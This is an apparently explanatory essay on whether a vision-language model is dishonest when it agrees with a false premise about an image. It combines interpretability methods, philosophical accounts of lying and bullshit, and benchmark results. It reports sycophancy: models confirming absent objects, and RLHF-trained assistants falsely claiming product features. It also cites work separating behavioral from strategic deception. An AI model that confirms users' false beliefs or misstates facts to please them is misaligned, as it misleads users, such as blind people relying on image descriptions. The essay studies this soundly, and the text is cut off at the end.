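# Is a Vision-Language Model Dishonest When It Agrees With a False Claim About an Image?

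## A model agrees that an absent object is in the picture

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to describe photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. Sometimes a user says something false about a picture and the model agrees. Whether that makes the model dishonest depends partly on what counts as lying or believing, and partly on how the model produced its answer, because two models can give the same false answer through quite different internal processes.

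In a hypothetical example, a user gives a model a photograph of a kitchen with a fridge, a table and some cupboards. The photograph contains no dog, no picture of a dog, and nothing that looks much like one. The user asks, "What colour is the dog by the fridge?" and the model answers, "Brown."

In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked ten models where an absent object was in a picture. When the object was an ordinary one, like the dog, the models rejected the premise 73% of the time on average. The best model rejected it 94% of the time and the worst 19%.

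### From photograph to answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a component that joins the two. The encoder typically cuts the photograph into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It then refines the vectors so that each one also reflects the rest of the photograph. The joining component converts these vectors into visual tokens, which the language model can process. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) explains that in the Qwen3-VL models, this component compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token.

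The model converts the question in a similar way, splitting it into text tokens (words or pieces of words) and giving each a vector. The language model therefore receives one long row of vectors, first for the regions of the kitchen picture and then for the question about the dog.

This row passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and every layer updates every vector. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens* that a position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the end of the row into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and takes the next token, here "Brown", from that distribution. For a longer answer, the model appends the new token to the row and runs again.

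In most current models the image comes before the question, so under the one-way rule the hidden states at the image's positions cannot depend on the question, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused*. For the kitchen picture, those states are the same whether the user asks "Is there a dog?" or "What colour is the dog?" Any effect of the false premise has to arise at later positions, where the model processes the user's words and prepares its answer.

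### Reading and altering hidden states

Hidden states come without labels, so researchers need tools to find out what they carry.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model. For the kitchen picture, they would collect hidden states from many pictures with and without dogs, train the classifier on them, and see whether it classifies the kitchen picture as containing a dog. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) names the need for labelled data and separate classifiers as the method's main drawback. A more serious drawback for questions about honesty is that a probe can succeed by using information that the model never uses.

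The logit lens applies the model's last step to a hidden state from a middle layer, showing which tokens would lead if that layer were the final one. In the kitchen run, it might show "None" ahead at layer 15 and "Brown" ahead by layer 25. Lincroft and colleagues warn that this is an approximation. Later layers can overwrite a leading token, and information that the model relies on may never appear as a leading token.

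In activation patching, researchers overwrite some of a model's hidden states in one run with states saved from a run on a different input, then check whether the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In the kitchen example, the saved states could come from the run in which the user asked "Is there a dog by the fridge?" and the model said no. They would have to come from the word positions, since the states at the image positions are identical in both runs. If patching them in changes the answer from "Brown" to "There is no dog", they carried something that can determine the answer. If the model still answers "Brown", the answer does not depend on those states, or at least not on them alone.

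Steering means altering a model's hidden states along a chosen direction. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) groups it with methods that infer what a component does from how the output changes. The direction might be the average difference between hidden states in runs where a model objected to a false claim and runs where it accepted one. If adding that direction makes the model correct the user about the dog, the direction affects the behaviour, but it could just as well represent a readiness to contradict people as a belief that the kitchen is empty.

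### When the model gets the picture wrong

The model may have answered "Brown" because it misperceived the kitchen, in which case the question of honesty would not arise. Veikherman and colleagues distinguish errors in which the hidden states lack the visual evidence for the right answer from errors in which the hidden states contain that evidence but the model fails to use it. Both kinds of error produce the same wrong answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one occurred.

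Their test questions concern things that are in the image, such as a red traffic light that a model calls green. The redness belongs to the patches that show the light, but no patch of the kitchen shows the lack of a dog. The image's hidden states may just contain nothing dog-like, in which case some later position has to check the whole picture to establish that there is no dog. So a model can represent every cupboard correctly and still fail to register the absence, because it never made that check. This failure looks more like carelessness than deceit, and it differs from the cruder error of mistaking a brown bag for a dog.

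The easiest check is to ask directly whether there is a dog in the picture. If the model answers yes, it has probably misperceived the image. If it answers no, the image's hidden states contained enough information for a correct answer, and since those states are the same under both questions, the wording of the loaded question must have caused the error. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison with harder objects that resemble something in the picture, such as a magazine where the picture shows a newspaper. Among models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, more than two thirds of the wrong answers to loaded questions were on items where the same model had answered the direct question correctly.

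That is good evidence against simple misperception in most of those cases, but weaker evidence that the model detected the object's absence when it answered wrongly. The direct question may have led it to search the image for the object when the loaded question did not.

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tries to classify errors using evidence from within a single run. Some models generally lean towards "yes" and others towards "no", and Zhang labels every error that follows the model's lean "prior-override". The remaining errors are "encoded-but-disconnected" if the logit lens shows the correct answer leading at some middle layer, and "perception failure" otherwise. Zhang adds that calling an error "encoded-but-disconnected" is not a claim that the model "knows" the answer. This caution seems right, because a model that agrees despite contrary evidence in its hidden states is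 not necessarily agreeing against what it believes.

### Five descriptions of the answer

Even if the model did not misperceive the kitchen, its answer "Brown" could be at least five things: a lie, a change of mind caused by the user, the product of an unresolved conflict, a remark made without regard to truth, or no assertion at all. Each possibility requires something different to be happening inside the model.

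To lie is, roughly, to assert what one believes to be false. For the model to be lying, its hidden states must contain something that deserves to count as a belief that there is no dog, and that belief must last until the model answers. A trace of the dog's absence at layer 10 would not be enough if later layers erased it. Many definitions also require an intention to deceive, which is much more demanding. The model would need to represent the effect of "Brown" on the user, and this representation would have to help cause the answer.

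People can also be persuaded that they saw something they didn't. Wang and colleagues cite work from 1975 by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who found that questions falsely presupposing an object made people more likely to report later that they had seen it. If the user has convinced the model in this way, "Brown" is an honest mistake. The image's hidden states would stay the same, but the states further along the row would switch from representing an empty floor to representing a dog, and the earlier verdict would no longer be represented there. Continuing the conversation to see whether the model sticks to the dog would be a poor test of this, because a liar would also stick to the story and the model's own "Brown" is by then part of the text that it continues.

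A model need not settle whether there is a dog in the picture before it produces a token. Its hidden states could contain both evidence from the picture that there is no dog and a representation of a dog introduced by the user's words. If so, a probe should find both when the model answers, and the answer should be unstable. A small change of wording, or a second sample from the same probabilities, might produce "I don't see a dog." Calling the model's agreement a lie would then wrongly assume that it had a settled view.

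The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called indifference to truth bullshit. In this case, the model may well contain a signal that the dog is absent, and a probe may easily detect it, but the signal does not affect the choice of "Brown". The model gives that answer because colour words follow questions about colour and many dogs are brown. Patching the signal in or out should therefore not change the answer. The image could still affect the answer in other ways (the brown might come from the cupboards), so showing that the answer depends on the image does not show that it depends on whether the dog is there.

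Lastly, the model may assert nothing. Two arguments for this are easily confused. The first is that no hidden state does in the model what a belief does in a person, so the model has no belief for "Brown" to contradict. The second is that the model answers inside the user's supposition, as a reader might answer a question about a character in a novel, and makes no claim outside it. People who make the first argument often say that the model only predicts the next token. That is also true when the model answers "There is no dog," so if the argument shows that "Brown" asserts nothing, it shows the same of every correct answer.

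Real cases can be hard to classify. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-Plus whether a licence plate was to the left or the right of a street sign, and they print its written reasoning. The reasoning includes a statement that there is no licence plate, followed by "But I have to answer the question." The next part is about which nearby sign the user might have mistaken for a plate, and the model's final answer is that the licence plate is to the right. This answer can be read as a lie, because it contradicts the reasoning, or as an attempt to guess what a confused user meant, delivered in a misleading form. The written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what produced the answer.

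### What "sycophancy" leaves open

The usual name for the model's behaviour is sycophancy: shifting an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want, at the cost of accuracy. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, who built the first benchmark of it for vision-language models, define it as following the user's preferences instead of the model's own accurate judgement. What they measure is leaner than that. The model first answers a multiple-choice question about an image correctly, the user then asks it to choose a wrong option, and the researchers count how often it gives in. In symbols, sycophancy occurs when

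$$P(y_{\text{false}} \mid C) > P(y_{\text{true}} \mid C),$$

where $C$ is the conversation so far, including the user's wrong opinion, and the two $y$'s are the wrong and the right answer. No judgement appears in the inequality. A model that lied, a model that came round to the user's view and a model with no views at all could get the same score.

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, give models a blank image and use "visual sycophancy" for cases in which a model detects the blankness and its next-word probabilities change, but it still commits to an answer about the picture. They say the term does not imply that the model seeks the user's approval, and their tests include no pressure from a user. They consider "visual akrasia", meaning action against one's own better evidence, equally apt. If a word for flattery and a word for weakness of will fit the same data equally well,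 we learn little about the cause from either.

### "There is a dog" and "the dog"

The user in the kitchen presupposed a dog without saying that there was one. The model could accept or deny an explicit claim such as "There is a dog by the fridge", but the presupposition in "What colour is the dog by the fridge?" is hard to challenge. Even "The dog isn't brown" takes the dog for granted. To object, the model has to set the question aside and raise something the user did not ask about. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) therefore treats such questions as a different task from yes/no questions about presence, since the model has to recognise the assumption without being asked to judge it.

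*Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) suggests one source of the failure. Every question in the training set Vision-OPD-6K concerns an object that is in the image, so a model trained on it never sees a question with a false premise. Models trained on questions like these described a real dog when they were shown a dog figurine and asked about a dog. A model trained to describe whatever was visible identified the figurine and rejected the question. These are a few chosen examples, so they show that the failure can arise this way but not how often it does.

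The form of the question also affects what the model has committed itself to. A model that answers "Yes" to "Is there a dog?" has said outright that there is one, but the answer "Brown" to "What color is the dog?" doesn't contain the word "dog". A description can also mention a thing without placing it in the scene, as with a bench "for people to sit on" or a picture of a cat. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) sorts the ways this can happen. Searching an answer for the object's name is therefore a bad way to find out what the answer claims. Most listeners would take "Brown" as confirming that there is a dog, and would feel misled if they found none in the kitchen. But going along with a presupposition may fall short of asserting it, and on most definitions a lie requires an assertion.

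## What lying requires and what else the agreement could be

Philosophers have never agreed on a definition of lying, but one definition has more supporters than the others, and most of its rivals are revisions of it. James Edwin Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), divides this traditional definition into four conditions. A liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. None of the four is straightforward to apply to a model that answers "Brown" when asked the color of a dog that isn't in the image.

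### The four conditions in the kitchen

Making a statement means using conventional signs to express a proposition. A nod can do this, and so can a one-word answer. "Brown", in reply to "What colour is the dog by the fridge?", expresses the proposition that the dog by the fridge is brown. Not every statement is an assertion, since an actor's line or an ironic remark is also a statement. But on the usual account the speaker must intend the hearer to recognise that the words have their standard meaning, so anyone who denies that models have intentions can conclude that they don't make statements and therefore can't lie.

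The second condition concerns what the speaker believes, whatever the facts are. Mahon's example is Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes this is false, so he has lied, even though the comrade happens to be there. By the same rule, a model that mistook a brown bag for a dog would be truthful if it answered "Brown" and untruthful if it denied seeing a dog, even though the kitchen contains no dog. On an accuracy test, the truthful answer would count as wrong and the untruthful one as right, so accuracy data cannot establish how often a model lies.

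Whether the answer to a loaded question is a lie can depend on one's theory of presupposition. Mahon describes a beggar who says that all his children need medical attention. He has no children, and he believes that what he said is neither true nor false. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan conclude that he isn't lying, though he may be trying to deceive, because he doesn't believe his statement is false. "The dog is brown" likewise presupposes something that doesn't exist. P. F. Strawson held that such a sentence has no truth value. According to Bertrand Russell, the sentence includes the claim that there is a dog, so it is false. Even a person who could see that the kitchen was empty, and who answered "Brown" to mislead someone, would therefore be lying on Russell's theory but not on Strawson's. It seems wrong for a judgment about lying to depend on a point of grammar,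 which is a good reason to follow the loaded question with a plain "So there is a dog?", since answering "Yes" to that would be false on either theory.

Some philosophers also think the belief condition is too strict. Thomas Carson requires only that the speaker not believe the statement to be true, and Seana Shiffrin counts people as liars if they make unqualified claims about a matter on which they have no view. These positions would change the verdict on some of the five descriptions of the model's answer. On Shiffrin's view, even a model with an unresolved conflict about the dog could be lying, since it gave an unqualified answer when it should have expressed doubt.

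A lie also needs an addressee whom the speaker believes to be a person who can understand it. A user qualifies. Many published tests have no user, only a script that sends the question and records the answer, but a model can still meet this condition if it takes the script for such a person. Someone who mistakes a wax dummy for a person and lies to it is still lying. A model that represented the exchange as an automated test might not meet the condition, even if it gave the same answer.

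### Confirming an error that the user already holds

The intention to deceive is the hardest condition to apply. The user believed the image showed a dog before the model said anything, and it seems odd to intend for someone to believe what they already believe.

Part of the oddness disappears once we consider how "Brown" changes the user's beliefs. The user asked because they did not know the dog's colour. The answer gives them a new false belief about the colour and reinforces their existing false belief about the dog.

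Helping someone keep a false belief can also be deception. The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deceiving doesn't require a statement, as lying does, but it has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. The most common objection to this definition is that it leaves out people who were already mistaken. Carson's version therefore adds causing someone to persist in a false belief. For Chisholm and Feehan, an act causes a belief to persist if the person would otherwise have lost it or given it up.

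In the kitchen example, the result of that test depends on who is asking. A blind user who has heard from a friend that the photograph shows a dog may have no other way to check. They would probably have stopped believing it if the model had answered "I don't see a dog", so answering "Brown" sustains the belief. A user who can see the photograph could check by looking. If they still ask about a dog, they may have misread a shadow or be thinking of another photograph, and "Brown" harms them by making a second look seem unnecessary. A user who would have insisted there was a dog whatever the model answered is no worse off for the agreement, at least on the question of whether there is a dog.

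Another amendment fits the case better. Bernard Williams held that a liar may aim to deceive the hearer about what the speaker believes. Mahon illustrates the difference with a crime boss who suspects that one of his men is a police informant and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss doesn't expect the man to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss does. This is a lie on Williams's definition but not on the traditional one. Agreement with a mistaken user is somewhat similar, because it makes a second observer seem to believe there is a dog. If the model's answer is a lie, it probably aims to give the user a false belief about what the model believes.

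Jennifer Lackey requires a still weaker intention, to conceal information from the hearer. A model that detected the dog's absence but left it out of the answer would come close to meeting that requirement, whatever the user already believed.

All these versions still require some kind of intention, and with it a representation of the answer's effect on the user. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by defining outputs as deceptive if they systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, with no mental state necessary. A model that regularly agreed that absent dogs were present would meet this definition, but so would a bathroom scale that always showed two kilos too little. This suggests that the definition omits something most people mean by "deception".

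Shi and colleagues reintroduce intent as a matter of degree. They call deception "behavioral" if it is a side effect of training, and "strategic" if the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and selects the output for that reason. They judge most current sycophancy to be plausibly behavioral. On this explanation, which they consider the likeliest, training rewarded answers that agreed with people, and the model learned to produce them. They acknowledge that the two kinds can look identical from outside. Researchers would have to vary the model's incentives or look for a representation of the user's beliefs in its hidden states to tell them apart.

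### Lies that fool nobody

Many philosophers now deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. Their main evidence is the bald-faced lie, which the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe. Carson describes a student who cheated but tells the dean that he didn't. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, and that the dean never punishes anyone who doesn't confess. Roy Sorensen describes a doctor in an Iraqi hospital during the war who tells a journalist, "I see no uniforms," while standing in a ward where anyone can see patients in uniform.

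The doctor's remark resembles an answer about a dog that the user can see isn't there. The closest match is a benchmark question, where the researchers who wrote it know there is no dog and the answer "Brown" misleads no one. If lying required deception, a model that recognised the test could hardly lie in its answers.

Philosophers who don't require an intention to deceive need another way to separate lies from jokes and play-acting. Carson's account requires that the liar speak in a setting where making a statement amounts to guaranteeing that it is true. Asking an assistant about a photograph seems to create such a setting, but a setting can stop providing that guarantee. Jennifer Saul doubts whether people who recite the slogans of a totalitarian state are lying, because everyone knows that the slogans are false and that the state demands them. If users came to expect chatbots to agree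 regardless of the facts, the answer "Brown" would be less of a guarantee than it is now, and so, on Carson's account, less of a lie.

Sorensen proposes instead that a lie needs only narrow plausibility, meaning that someone who had access only to the statement might believe it. "Brown" easily meets this condition, since a person who read the exchange without seeing the photograph would have no reason to doubt it.

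Andreas Stokke says that a liar proposes something they believe is false as common ground, which is what the parties accept for the purposes of the conversation. In the kitchen example, the user introduced the dog by presupposing it, and the model only accepted the presupposition and added a colour. Accepting a falsehood in this way can be innocent. In Robert Stalnaker's example, a party guest says that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, when everyone can tell that the drink isn't a martini. The others go along with it because the description picks out the right man. A model that took "the dog" to mean a brown bag, and gave the bag's colour, would be doing something similar. But if the picture contains nothing that the user could mean by "the dog", accepting the false presupposition doesn't help to communicate anything true.

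Critics reply that bald-faced lies are not really assertions and so are not lies either. Mahon presents the dispute as open. It matters for models because the intention to deceive is the hardest condition to look for in a network. If lying doesn't require that intention, the question is whether the model asserted something and believed the opposite. This is close to what AI researchers usually mean by dishonesty, which is wider than lying because it needs no intention to deceive, only a mismatch between what a speaker asserts and what it believes. The MASK benchmark, for instance, compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.

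### Indifference to truth

A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to depart from it, but Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter does not. *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential* (Fisher, 2024) reproduces a four-part summary of Frankfurt's account. Bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. They also don't care whether their audience believes it. They do intend to hide the fact that they are bullshitting. Finally, nobody can bullshit and lie in the same act. Fisher's example is a visiting politician who declares that the people make this town wonderful. He neither knows nor cares whether they do, or whether anyone is convinced, as long as he seems sincere.

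Sycophancy is an awkward fit for the part about the audience. A sycophantic answer depends heavily on what the user appears to believe, so in one sense the model is not indifferent to the user's beliefs. But an answer can depend on those beliefs without being aimed at changing or preserving them, and that may be enough to count as indifference.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply Frankfurt's idea to language models in general, including when their output is true. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers built it to produce text that looks like a truthful report and gave it no means of caring whether the text is true. More tentatively,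 they suggest that it also produces the hard kind, if a system's design can give it intentions. They reject the terms "lying" and "hallucinating" because both imply some concern with the truth, and "hallucinating" also suggests that the system has misperceived something.

That last objection is weaker against a vision-language model, because the model takes in a picture and can get it wrong. If it processes a bag as a dog, "misperceived" is a natural description of the error and fits much better than "indifferent".

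Fisher thinks Hicks and colleagues are broadly right but reach their conclusion too quickly. They treat indifference as the absence of an attitude, so anything without attitudes is automatically indifferent. Fisher accepts this but replies that something without attitudes may not be a speaker at all. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to form the word "hi", but neither is bullshitting, because neither has said anything. Fisher's own definition does not require a speaker. Under it, a system bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking question with a claim it has not first assessed for truth.

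On this view, whether a model is bullshitting depends on what happens before it answers, so a model can stop. Fisher's evidence is a prompt about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond. In October 2023 ChatGPT responded with a cheerful account of the accident that included photographers. In November it replied to the same prompt that it knew of no such incident and that the user might be misremembering. Fisher had the impression that the system had begun to check its answers. One prompt can't establish that, and training might have made the model wary of odd stories about politicians without teaching it to check anything. But the example is a text version of the kitchen question, because the user presupposes something that, as far as anyone knows, never happened.

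Fisher's definition separates two models that would both answer "Brown" when the picture shows no dog. One never compares the picture with the user's claim, so it is bullshitting. The other makes the comparison, detects no dog, and gives the colour anyway. Because it has assessed the claim, it isn't bullshitting, but it could be lying.

### Putting a number on indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a way to measure indifference across many answers. They need two things for each statement: the model's belief $p$, a probability between 0 and 1 that the statement is true, and its claim $y$, which is 1 if the model says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. Their Bullshit Index is one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two:

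$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief over the statements the model affirms, $\mu_0$ is the average over those it denies, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it affirms. An index near 0 means the claims follow the beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means they have little relation to them.

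Suppose a model looks at ten pictures, five with a dog and five without. Its belief that there is a dog is 0.9 for each of the first five and 0.1 for each of the others, so $\sigma$ is 0.4. Users suggest a dog every time. The model says "yes" to all five pictures with a dog and to four of the five without. The average belief behind its nine "yes" answers is $(5 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.1)/9$, or about 0.54, and the belief behind its single "no" is 0.1. Then

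$$r = \frac{0.544 - 0.1}{0.4}\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.33,$$

and the index is about 0.67.

If the model also says "yes" to the tenth picture, the index is undefined, because answers that never vary can't correlate with anything. The index therefore can't score the clearest case of indifference, a model that says "yes" to everything. Varying what the users suggest solves this problem. If each picture also comes with a user who says that there is no dog, a model that agrees with everyone will say "yes" and "no" equally often for both kinds of picture, so the correlation is 0 and the index is 1.

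A deeper difficulty is that a liar could get the same score. Imagine a courtier who knows which pictures contain dogs but tells every visitor what the visitor wants to hear. His claims are uncorrelated with his beliefs, so his index is also 1, although each of his false answers contradicts something he believes. Liang and colleagues look for lying at the other end of the scale, where the correlation approaches −1 because the speaker consistently says the reverse of what it believes. Hardly any human liar does that. People lie when it suits them, so an occasional liar scores as partly indifferent. The index usefully summarizes how far a model's claims depend on its beliefs over a set of questions, but it can't be used to classify a single answer such as "Brown".

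Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In their test, an assistant in a simulated shop had information about the products, and a customer asked about a particular feature. They compared two Llama models before and after this training and found that it raised the index by 0.285. With Llama-3-8b, the assistant's rate of claiming that a product had the feature rose from 12% to 68% when its information showed that the product lacked it, and from 21% to 85% when the information was missing.

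Liang and colleagues conclude that training left the models' grasp of the facts largely intact and weakened their commitment to reporting them. The results support this, although the facts still had some influence on the assistant's answers. After training, it claimed the feature 98% of the time when the product had it and 68% of the time when it didn't. The measure of belief is the probability that the model gives to each option of a multiple-choice question. That is also the model's own output, so the index compares two kinds of answer.

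### Whether "Brown" asserts anything

On most of these accounts, only a speaker who can make claims can lie, and on all of them, only such a speaker can be dishonest. Several philosophers doubt that a chatbot can make claims.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, collects three kinds of argument for the view that chatbot output is literally meaningless. The words may lack the right causal connection to the things they seem to be about. The system has no intention to communicate. It also doesn't follow linguistic conventions, since following a convention implies that one could have done otherwise. To explain how people still learn things from chatbots, Mallory proposes that users play a game of make-believe in which the output is a prop, as a doll is a prop in a child's game about a baby. The assistant says that the dog is brown only within the game, and nobody has actually said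 anything. Such a game can still inform the players about the real world, as when someone finds a town on a map by imagining Italy as a boot.

The proposal does not apply to the model's hidden states. Mallory treats whether a network represents anything as a separate question from whether its text means anything, just as a parrot's brain may represent its surroundings although the parrot's words have no meaning. A model could therefore represent an empty kitchen and print "Brown", and the two would not match even if the printed word asserted nothing.

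Rehak (2025) writes in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, "Current AI systems can neither lie nor con." Rehak argues that lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it, whereas an AI system outputs what its architecture and data dictate. Rehak thinks such systems can't even talk careless nonsense, because that would also require an internal state, a motivation and a model of other minds. Rehak therefore disagrees with Hicks and colleagues, as well as with anyone who says these systems lie. But Rehak infers too quickly from the mechanism that the systems lack knowledge. A network's output does follow from its architecture, its data and some randomness, but the network computes that output through hidden states that researchers can read and alter, and the dispute is over whether any of those states should count as knowledge.

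On the other side, Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, fine-tuning may give a model's sentences the function of being true or informative, and people keep using chatbots because the sentences are informative often enough. Second, chatbots seem to use sentences in different ways. Users object to a false sentence in an answer to a factual question but not in a short story they requested, which suggests that only the answer presents the sentence as fact. Third, chatbots behave much as people do when they assert something. They defend what they have said, give reasons for it, avoid contradicting it, and withdraw it when shown that it is wrong.

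Sycophancy partly undermines this last reason. A person who retracts a claim in the face of good evidence shows a commitment to getting things right, but a model doesn't show that commitment if it retracts a claim because the user disapproved and would have retracted a true one just as readily. Although retracting claims makes chatbots look like asserters, this evidence is weakest in the conversations at issue here.

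Williams and Bayne also set out the objections, among them that chatbots don't understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, and don't keep track of what their listeners think. The objection about understanding rests partly on the premise that a chatbot's world consists only of text. That premise doesn't hold for a vision-language model, since a photograph of a real dog can affect its answers about dogs.

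Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, raise a different objection and conclude that current systems do not assert. They argue that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing things, and that others must be able to sanction the asserter for getting things wrong. A language model trained only to predict the next word does not meet the first condition. Fine-tuning for correctness may fix that, but the second condition remains a problem.

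Williams and Bayne explain why. A speaker is open to sanction in this sense only if its listeners keep track of its credibility, as chatbots' listeners do. The speaker must also respond to this tracking, and training on human ratings arguably makes chatbots do so. Finally, losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but no one would say that it had been punished or had made an assertion. They think current models are like the thermometer, because there is little reason to believe that the models are conscious or care about anything.

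Someone could answer that the company behind the model does the asserting and has plenty to lose. Rehak takes this view of responsibility and directs all complaints to the organisations that run such systems. The usual analogy is a father who sends his young daughter to buy flour. The child speaks, but the father makes the request. Williams and Bayne object that a typical chat has no clear counterpart to the father. The kitchen photograph supports their point, since nobody at the company has seen it. The company may be to blame for selling a product that agrees too easily, but it can't have lied about this dog because it had no belief about it. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, sees only two options: either these machines do not speak, or people must broaden their notion of responsibility to include them.

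Williams and Bayne take a middle position. They draw on how the ability to assert develops to argue for a category of proto-assertion, and they place chatbots in it. On that view, "Brown" could be at most a proto-lie, which may be a fair description. This position also seems to suit empirical work best, because researchers can ask whether a model's claims match its internal states without first settling whether the model is a full member of the community of speakers.

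### Knowing that assertions express beliefs

If asserting something commits a speaker to believing it, one might expect a competent speaker to have some grasp of that commitment. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that a sentence like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true yet absurd to assert. The speaker implies that they believe it is raining, then denies believing it. Someone who told the user about a brown dog while knowing that the kitchen was empty would be in a similar position, except that a liar doesn't admit the disbelief.

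In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues published the first test of Moore's paradox on language models in *Assertion and Belief*. They turned each of 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", into a Moorean sentence ("..., but I don't believe that"), a harmless one ("..., but that's okay") and a contradiction ("..., but it isn't"). Twelve models from the Qwen, K2, Gemma and Claude families then judged whether a speaker called Robin made sense in saying each sentence. Overall, the models judged that the Moorean sentences made less sense than the harmless ones but more than the contradictions, as people do.

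The models were not just recognising a familiar string of words. They accepted paraphrases of the Moorean sentence no more often overall, and their judgement changed when Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adding a comment. That setting removes the absurdity because someone reading aloud doesn't vouch for the text. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. The same change shifted acceptance of the harmless sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

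Zheng and colleagues then investigated where the judgement came from. A listener who reasons about speakers would work backwards from what Robin said to the situations in which Robin would say it. They described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had and what Robin believed, and asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in each. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and asked which situation Robin was probably in. The two sets of answers often failed to match. When the models reasoned first, they accepted the Moorean sentence as possible in 27% to 58% of the situations where, according to their answers to the first question, Robin would never say it. Their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling the paradox from philosophy. More than 89% of the reasoning texts from the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name.

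The models seem to have learned that such sentences are bad without working it out from what an assertion requires of a speaker. The test did not include the largest proprietary models. All the questions were also about Robin, and how a model judges Robin's sincerity is poor evidence about whether its own claims express anything, since a person can know every rule of honest conversation and break them all. The study is still a reason not to read too much into a model's fluent explanation of why one shouldn't assert what one doesn't believe.

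### People who agreed about the lines

People also say things about pictures that they can see are false. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line before the student answered. People who judged the lines without this pressure made almost no mistakes. In a 1956 monograph covering 123 students, Asch reported that the students went along with the group on about 37% of those 12 rounds, though roughly a quarter of them never did.

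Asch interviewed the students afterwards and divided those who gave in by what the group had changed. A very few seemed to have changed their perception, and reported that the line the group chose had come to look right to them. Most had changed their judgement. They still saw a different line as the match, but decided that their eyes must be wrong because everyone else disagreed. The rest had changed only their action. They knew the group's answer was wrong and gave it anyway so as not to stand out.

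Only this last kind of student could be lying, and the case is odd in the same way as the kitchen example. The student wasn't trying to convince the others about the line, since they already seemed convinced, but wanted them to believe that he or she saw it the same way. That counts as a lie under Williams's amendment but not under the traditional definition.

If a model receives the image before the question, the user's claim can't change its perception in the strict sense. The claim can change its judgement, because the model can combine evidence from the picture with the claim at later positions. Such a change can be reasonable, since a user who took the photograph may know about a dog that is barely visible, and a sensible observer gives that some weight. If only the model's action changes, it keeps the verdict "no dog" up to the moment it answers.

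The comparison has limits. Asch's students risked looking foolish in front of a room full of people, and in later variations a single opponent hardly swayed them, whereas one user is often enough to sway a model. So embarrassment like the students' probably doesn't explain the model's agreement, and learned habits of answering are a likelier source.

Asch's way of telling the groups apart only partly works for models. The interviews relied on the students' own explanations, and a student ashamed of giving in might well prefer to say that they had doubted their eyes. A model's account of its own answer is at least as doubtful. Asch also had some students write their answers privately while the group still spoke aloud, and they agreed with the group far less often. This is evidence that many public answers had not reflected a change of perception or judgement. The nearest equivalent for a model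 is to ask about the dog again in a new conversation. But this removes the user's claim as well as the pressure to agree, so it can't show what the model would have concluded after the user made the claim.

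## When an internal signal counts as a belief

Asch could only ask his students what they had seen, but researchers can also examine a model's hidden states. A natural plan is to train a probe to recognise dogs from those states, run it while the model answers "Brown", and call the answer dishonest if the probe detects no dog.

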